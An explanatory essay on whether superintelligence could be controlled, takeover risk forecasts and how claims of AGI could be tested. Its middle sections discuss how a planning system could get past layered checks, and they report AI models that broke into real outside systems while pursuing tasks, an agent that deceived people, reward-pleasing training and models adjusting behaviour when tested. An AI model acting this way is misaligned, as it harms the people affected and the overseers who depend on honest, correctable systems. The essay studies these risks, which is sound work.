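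Some versions of the argument exaggerate what a superintelligence could do. *The Power of Intelligence* observes that people often assume its power would be practically unbounded, although the laws of physics would limit it. It would have to wait for factories and experiments, for instance, which would give people time to respond. But it would not need unlimited power to take control, any more than an army needs it to overthrow a government.

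Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also criticise the idea of an "all powerful" superintelligence that overcomes every legal, organisational and social obstacle. They find this idea among AI chief executives and, more surprisingly, among some of the industry's strongest critics. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation.

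They recommend many kinds of defence against AI risks, including alignment, which means making a system's goals match what people intend. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital that can use paper records can keep treating patients after an attack on its computers. Such resilience would help more against dangerous but limited systems than against one that could anticipate each recovery and plan around it.

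### Whether a better planner could get past every check

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, supports the second premise by comparing people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. He also says there are few examples in nature of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the moves but can safely predict the result, assuming both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster with only a king will lose to a competent amateur with a king and queen. The people who oversee an AI have a similar advantage at first, because they own its computers and decide what it can connect to.

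In slides about the essay, Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". He distinguishes three limits on human ability. Computation limits people at chess, so a faster machine wins easily. Writing has intrinsic limits, which suggests that even a perfect writer might not be much better than a very good one. A lack of knowledge limits medical research, and more thinking cannot replace a missing experiment.

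Getting round human checks probably involves all three. Finding a flaw in software is quite like chess, because a system can try many possibilities and see at once whether one works. Persuading a suspicious official is less like chess, so a machine's advantage there may be smaller. Technical barriers will therefore probably weaken before human ones.

Adding more checks helps much less against a system that plans around them than against accidents. If an organisation has five independent checks and each misses 10% of accidental errors, only one error in 100,000 will get past all five. But if a system that studies the checks has a 90% chance of getting past each one, it will get past all five about 59% of the time.

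*Superintelligence cannot be contained* gives a mathematical version of the second premise. Imagine a program that runs some calculation and harms people only if the calculation finishes. A perfect test for harmful programs would also show whether any given calculation finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no test can do this for every calculation, so a perfect test for harmful programs cannot exist. People could still refuse to run any program that they cannot prove safe, but this would currently rule out large language models, because nobody can prove that one is safe.

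Whether control is adequate depends on how capable the system is compared with the means of controlling it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

C_AI is the capability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. Suppose that, on some scale, AI capability rises from 20 to 40 while control rises from 60 to 70. The gap, C_AI − C_control, grows from −40 to −30, but control still exceeds capability. A growing gap is a warning, but it does not by itself show that control is inadequate. Control can also fail against a system that is weaker than people in most ways, if enough copies are in use or if it makes important decisions. The formula clarifies the question but cannot answer it, because nobody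 has a common unit for the two quantities.

### Whether its goals would differ from ours

The case for the third premise comes from how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped to invent, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. According to Field, Hinton objects that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended. Similarly, top marks alone do not show whether a student has learned the subject or learned to cheat.

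*Framework for a Hypercapable World* replies that whether a system has dangerous goals depends on how it is designed. A system that persistently pursued an unlimited goal would tend to gather resources and protect itself, because both help with almost any goal. But high capability does not require such goals, and developers could build systems that each do a defined task and then stop. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence automatically produces a desire for power. It is less reassuring about what companies will build, since customers also want agents that work for weeks without supervision.

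Some evidence comes from security tests in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Christiano's example in Toronto was a separate British government test, in which a Claude agent deceived people who stood in its way.

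These cases support a modest version of the third premise, because the models pursued the goals people had given them in ways those people would not have accepted. The cases do not show that the models had lasting goals of their own, but a system can cause harm without such goals, and a more capable system with the same fault could cause much more harm.

Tests may also give an incomplete picture of how an AI system will behave once people are using it. Christiano says that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the tester wants.

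### Using AI to oversee AI

The second premise compares the system with humans, but humans could have help from other AI systems. They could use a system they trust to check a slightly more capable one, and then use that one to check the next. This might work even if the overseer is always weaker than the system it checks, because checking work is often easier than doing it. In the same framework, AI that people can steer can help keep other AI steerable. Good's docile machine, which explains how to control it, is an early version of this idea.

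The method requires the first overseer to be trustworthy and each later one to remain so. Systems trained in similar ways may also share the same blind spots, in which case having one check another adds little. According to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working through the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence.

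Christiano is also uncertain. According to the introduction to an interview with him (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he expects better training and grading to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving AI. A combination of approaches could have better odds. For example, if three approaches each had an independent 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one works. The chance would be much lower if the same problem could make all three fail.

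### Christiano's warning

Christiano told a Toronto audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, he means AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He puts the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

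In the interview with Patel, he said the risk of a takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover could happen only after superintelligence, these figures would imply a more than 30% chance of a takeover within the year if superintelligence arrived in that time.

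Christiano argues that AI is increasingly automating AI research, which could make AI improve very quickly. He thinks people would probably lose control of the systems at some point. Developers might not notice the danger in time, and competition would make them reluctant to stop. Even if they did stop, their security is too weak to prevent a rival country from stealing the technology and continuing. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop training bigger, smarter models now, before they face that choice, and to build the means to slow down later.

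He told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view on a pause (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). But he had expressed similar concerns when he joined the board in September, writing that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, 2026).

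His percentages are personal judgements, and his weakest assumption is probably the speed of automated research. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but in their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled supports Christiano, although it covers only well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between them, calling the loss of control of the future during 2027 a realistic but unlikely possibility.

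People also disagree about which mistake would be worse. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would do much harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Christiano would presumably reply that people could end a pause but might never reverse a takeover. The possibility of permanent loss of control is a strong reason for precaution if the risk of a takeover is anywhere near 10%, but a much weaker one if that risk is negligible.

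### Which definitions already assume the answer

Most definitions of superintelligence concern ability and leave open whether people could control the system. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, give separate definitions of AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence, none of which mentions control. Mowshowitz likewise treats three events as separate: the arrival of superintelligence, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and a visible takeover.

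Other descriptions include power, such as Patel's reference to superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government". People could not control such a system by force, but it might still obey them, as armies in most democracies obey governments they could overthrow. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further, claiming that superintelligence "by its nature" cannot be reliably controlled by any human institution. If that were part of the definition, a system that people could reliably control would not count as superintelligent, however capable it was.

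| Definition of superintelligence | Does loss of control follow from the definition? |
|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No, because he allows for a docile one |
| Bostrom's definition | No, because it covers performance and not goals |
| Twice the gap between the best human and the median professional | No, for the same reason |
| Better than a research field working for ten years | No, for the same reason |
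| Humans add nothing to its performance | No, because people might still be able to switch it off |
| Able to achieve its goals in the real world whatever people do | Yes, if its goals conflict with theirs |
| Powerful enough to overthrow a government | Control by force is impossible, but the system might obey |
| Beyond reliable human control by nature | Yes |

The Legg-Hutter score resembles the sixth definition in that it measures an agent's ability to achieve goals, but it averages over all computable environments. An agent with a high score might therefore still fail to achieve its goals in our world, where people may control its power supply.

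## What evidence could settle the comparison

Better tests would settle some disputes about AI and human capability but not others. Whether people could control a superintelligence is a question of fact, although nobody can answer it yet. Whether a system that people can control still counts as a superintelligence depends on how the word is defined. Two people who agree that the risk of losing control is 10% may still disagree about whether it is worth taking, because their values differ.

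### Facts, definitions and values

Evidence can settle whether a model meets Epoch AI's standard for its employees, whether experts still improve a machine's answers, and whether AI can do AI research without people. It cannot settle whether to compare AI with the median adult or the best expert, or how large a lead superintelligence requires. People have to agree on those points before anyone can run a test. Evidence alone also cannot settle whether to pause AI development, or which decisions people should keep even if a machine would decide better.

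Agreeing on a definition of AGI would still leave much to argue about. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Agreeing on the facts would not settle policy either, because a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation differently.

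No single test can settle some factual disputes about theories of progress. One is whether gains on tasks that a program can check will carry over to tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November update. That result fits the view that the gains don't carry over, but also the view that they carry over slowly. Repeating the test on later models would gradually provide evidence for one view over the other.

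### What a test has to fix in advance

Two forecasts for 2025 show how much a prediction's wording affects how easily it can be judged. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, and the outcome was clear. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. The review *2025 in AI predictions* could only call this "mostly false", because the uneven abilities of AI systems made it hard to evaluate.

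The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, will face the same problem because it predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), points out that Benaich's report otherwise scores its predictions strictly. It marks a prediction with several conditions against all of them, not just the easiest. By that rule, two of last year's ten predictions came true, five were partly right and three failed.

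A decisive test has to fix the tasks, the people used for comparison, the tools, the cost, the scoring and the judges before anyone sees the results. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) gives detailed rules for several of these. Each family of tasks, such as web browsing or programming, must contain at least five tasks, so that one lucky success doesn't count as ability across the whole field. Testers must also change the layout of websites and tools during the evaluation to catch a system that has only learned one version. The rules for counting costs must stay the same while systems compete on the same ranking, so that a bigger budget isn't mistaken for greater ability. Testers must also keep enough records for outsiders to repeat the runs.

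Human performance must be measured as carefully as the AI system's. DeepMind's baseline protocol, which gives a representative sample of adults the same tasks under the same conditions as the system, would work for a claim about ordinary people, but a claim about experts needs a sample of experts. The judges should have nothing to gain from the result, which rules out the company that built the system.

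Even a detailed standard can be ambiguous. Chojecki's verbal definition of "full AGI" requires a system to match human professionals in all task families, but the numerical threshold for generality is 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could allow a system to fail in some of them. A company and its critics could both quote the standard correctly and still disagree about whether a system meets it.

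### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

The best-known attempt to fix a test in advance is a bet made on 30 December 2024 between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage should accept those odds only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91%.

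The judges will decide after the deadline, so the tasks have no official score yet. One might expect an ordinary adult to do the first four, the next two need an expert, and the last four would test the most skilled people alive.

| Task | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Nothing decisive |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies | Nothing decisive |
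| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Nothing decisive |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Strong on ARC-AGI-3's simple games, but commercial games are more complex |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Nothing decisive |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Agents finish week-long software tasks, but not reliably |
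| Write Pulitzer-quality books | Nothing decisive |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays | Nothing decisive |
| Make Nobel-quality, paradigm-shifting discoveries | Famous theorems proved, with disputed or shared credit |
| Turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Very strong, but not yet on the bet's terms |

An AI that did the first six tasks would still need to do two of the last four. Translating proofs is the most likely of those four, since AI has already put proofs of the Navier-Stokes result and the Riemann hypothesis into checkable form. But the amended rule requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and a system that succeeded on 97% of such papers would get all 20 right only about 54% of the time.

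Brundage would then need a book, a screenplay or a discovery. All three require "little or no human involvement", so the judges might not count the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a discovery, since a mathematician steered the search. They might also doubt that the proof is paradigm-shifting if it has taught mathematicians little.

The bet defines the resources and judging well, but the scoring much more loosely. It allows about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, and some tailoring, but not ten completely separate systems. Both sides have to accept the judges, who can take months and consult anyone. However, the bet sets no pass rate for "reliably", and whether a book is good enough for a Pulitzer is a matter of taste.

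The human standard is also odd, because hardly anyone could do eight of these tasks. An AI that failed the bet might still be as capable as most people. Failing several of the first four tasks would be much stronger evidence against AGI than failing to write a great screenplay. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

Soon after the bet began, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On separate questions with a 2030 deadline, forecasters put the chance of AI mastering novels at 99% and proofs at 90%. These forecasts are weak evidence of the current odds because they predate everything in the right-hand column of the table.

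### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft had far more money at stake. In 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which left open how anyone would know when AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the terms from there. The only public definition was in OpenAI's Charter. In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement defined AGI differently, as the point when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

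A profit figure is easier to check than a phrase like "most economically valuable work", but profit is a poor measure of generality. A popular system with narrow abilities might earn enough to qualify, while a general system might not if competitors forced OpenAI to sell it cheaply.

Because the decision was OpenAI's to make, Microsoft reportedly worried that its partner would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). Under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced that October, confirmation by the independent panel would have had these effects:

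- OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which were otherwise due to end in 2030.
- Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

In February 2026, the companies said the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) says OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Quartz (2026) concludes that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether AGI exists to work out what the companies owe each other.

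Willison infers that the AGI clause is dead, and Greg Brockman's September remark that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract supports this. The April announcement doesn't mention AGI or the rights to research methods, so it doesn't show by itself that every reference to AGI is gone. But the companies did tie the payments to a date and a cap instead of an uncertain event.

### Measuring above the human range

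Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such an agreement would require measuring intelligence on a scale that continues beyond the best humans, which is harder than measuring AGI.

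Most tests cannot measure ability above the level of the best humans, because people write the questions, supply the answers and grade the work. When a system disagrees with the official answer, either one may be wrong. Percentiles have the same limit because they rank a system against people. Even below that level, Kinniment and colleagues at METR describe the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

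Direct contests don't need a human examiner. If one chess program is rated 200 Elo points above the best human, and a second is rated 200 points above the first, the first would score about 76% against the human and the second about 91%. Testers could estimate the second figure without having the human play the second program, and they could extend the chain for as long as they had stronger opponents to add. But this method requires a clear winner, and most work has none. If two AI systems debated economic policy before human judges, the contest might measure persuasiveness instead of the quality of the policies.

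Testers can also generate harder and harder environments automatically. The AGI Society describes one such test, which José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed for agents of very different levels and speeds.

Problems whose answers a program can check, such as proofs, can also test systems well above the human range. Testers could measure how far above that range a system is by giving it problems that experts have tried to solve without success for 1, 10 and 100 years and seeing where it starts to fail. Years are a rough measure, since some problems stay open only because few people try them. The method covers only fields where a program can recognise a right answer.

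Forecasts cover much more of the world, including politics and business, and events eventually show who was right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% costs 0.04 and one of 60% costs 0.16, so lower scores are better. Chojecki compares a system with a reference forecaster:

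skill = 1 − (system's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score).

The reference in the skill formula can be a simple rule, but using the best human forecasters makes the result a comparison with people. If they average 0.16 on a thousand questions and the system averages 0.12, its skill is 1 − 0.12/0.16, or 0.25. Chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be, since nobody can predict fair coin tosses, so even the best possible system might have only a small lead over people. Testers also have to wait for the outcomes, so a ten-year forecast is of little use for evaluating a model that its developer will replace within months.

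Consistency tests check whether a system's answers fit together, so they need neither a better player nor a known outcome. A system that gives a candidate a 30% chance of winning an election, and a 40% chance of winning it and then raising taxes, has made a mistake whatever happens. A chess program should give a position the same value after the testers swap the colours and turn the board round. These tests can expose errors that no human expert would spot, but passing them proves little, because a system can be consistent and still be wrong.

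### A certain lead is not always a large one

Once testers have scores for a system and for people on the same tasks, they can express the system's lead as a margin:

margin = average lead ÷ (spread ÷ √n).

The spread is the standard deviation of the lead from task to task, and n is the number of tasks. The margin is the number of standard errors the lead is above zero. Here are two cases on a scale from 0 to 1.

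| | Average lead | Spread | Tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.10 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.10 ÷ 0.025 = 4 |
| System B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 0.01 ÷ 0.0025 = 4 |

If a system were no better than people, chance would produce a margin of 4 standard errors or more only about once in 30,000 tests, so testers can be equally sure that both systems are ahead. But the two leads differ in size. If people average 70%, System A averages 80% and System B averages 71%. Assuming the leads follow a bell curve across tasks, System A does better than people on about 66% of tasks and System B on about 52%. With a million tasks, even a lead of 0.1 percentage points would give a margin of 4 standard errors.

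A large statistical margin shows that a lead is real, but not that the system is "far" above human performance, as definitions of superintelligence require. To show that, testers need to report the size of the lead, preferably in meaningful units such as the number of patients correctly diagnosed.

A system can also lead on average while trailing in whole fields. Chojecki therefore measures coverage, the share of task families in which a system's average quality reaches a set threshold. Suppose a system leads by 0.20 in seven families and trails by about 0.13 in the other three. Its average lead is 0.10, the same as System A's, but if the threshold is the human average, its coverage is 70%. It would fail any definition that requires superiority in virtually all fields.

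### How definitions move forecasts

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
| Same survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI beats top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median expert 2050 |
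| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researcher that makes human researchers unnecessary | Likely in 2027 |
| Same project | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Sarma and colleagues explain that the survey's two medians differ partly because full automation requires people to adopt the machines as well as build them. Even with the same definition, framing the question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The medians also fell in the year since the previous survey, the first by 13 years and the second by 48.

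A difference in definitions cannot explain why the AI Futures Project's forecast is so much earlier than the panel's. TED-AI has to beat top experts, while the panel's AGI only has to beat people at the 90th percentile, so TED-AI should come later. The panel's limit on cost makes its milestone somewhat harder to reach, but hardly enough to add two decades. The two groups must disagree about how fast AI will improve. The panel also answered in April and May, before the summer's models and the autumn's proofs. Its date of 2050 assumes that AGI comes this century, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted in June when it gave the median superforecaster's date as 2047.

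New evidence can change such forecasts substantially. Less than three months before the November update, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 by then. METR's acceleration estimate implied that it already was. Lifland and colleagues then extended the trend in several ways, which gave dates for the automated researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. They all now expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Every method relies on recent data from a few sources, so the agreement between them is weaker support than it seems.

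Track records help somewhat in choosing between forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitics, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give less weight to the panel's late dates, but 18 months of forecasts about benchmarks and products do not show who is right about a harder milestone.

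Financial markets can show whether investors expect AI to cause explosive growth soon, but they do not measure what AI systems can do. If investors expected such growth, people who expected to be much richer would save less, and companies would borrow more to invest. Both would push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the market did not seem to react when Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived. This is evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth, but they could be wrong, and a machine could match people at most tasks and still take years to change the economy.

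### Results that should change people's minds

Sarma and colleagues want planners to name in advance the results that would make them reconsider. They suggest that people should revise long timelines if AI systems independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if more than half of AI research is automated. The same approach works for the wider dispute over how AI compares with human general capability.

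| Possible result | Whose view it should change |
|---|---|
| Judges find that AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Marcus, and others who expect models to fail outside familiar tasks |
| AI fails several of the four tasks that ordinary adults can do | Brundage, and Chen and colleagues, who think AGI already exists |
| Models meet Epoch AI's standard for employees on most tasks that no program can check | People who think rapid progress will stay confined to checkable work |
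| Scores on checkable tasks keep rising through 2028, but work that needs judgement stays at its 2026 level | Christiano and the AI Futures Project, who expect automated research to speed up AI greatly |
| 2027 ends without an automated AI researcher, although nobody slowed down | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI automates more than half of AI research | Experts who expect AGI around 2050 |
| Experts' corrections no longer improve an AI's forecasts or plans in blind trials | People who think human judgement still makes such work better |
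| An AI beats the best human forecasters by a large lead in nearly every field | People who think superhuman performance is limited to mathematics and games |
| An AI passes every test of behaviour that anyone proposes | Not Feser, who thinks no behaviour can show that a computer understands |
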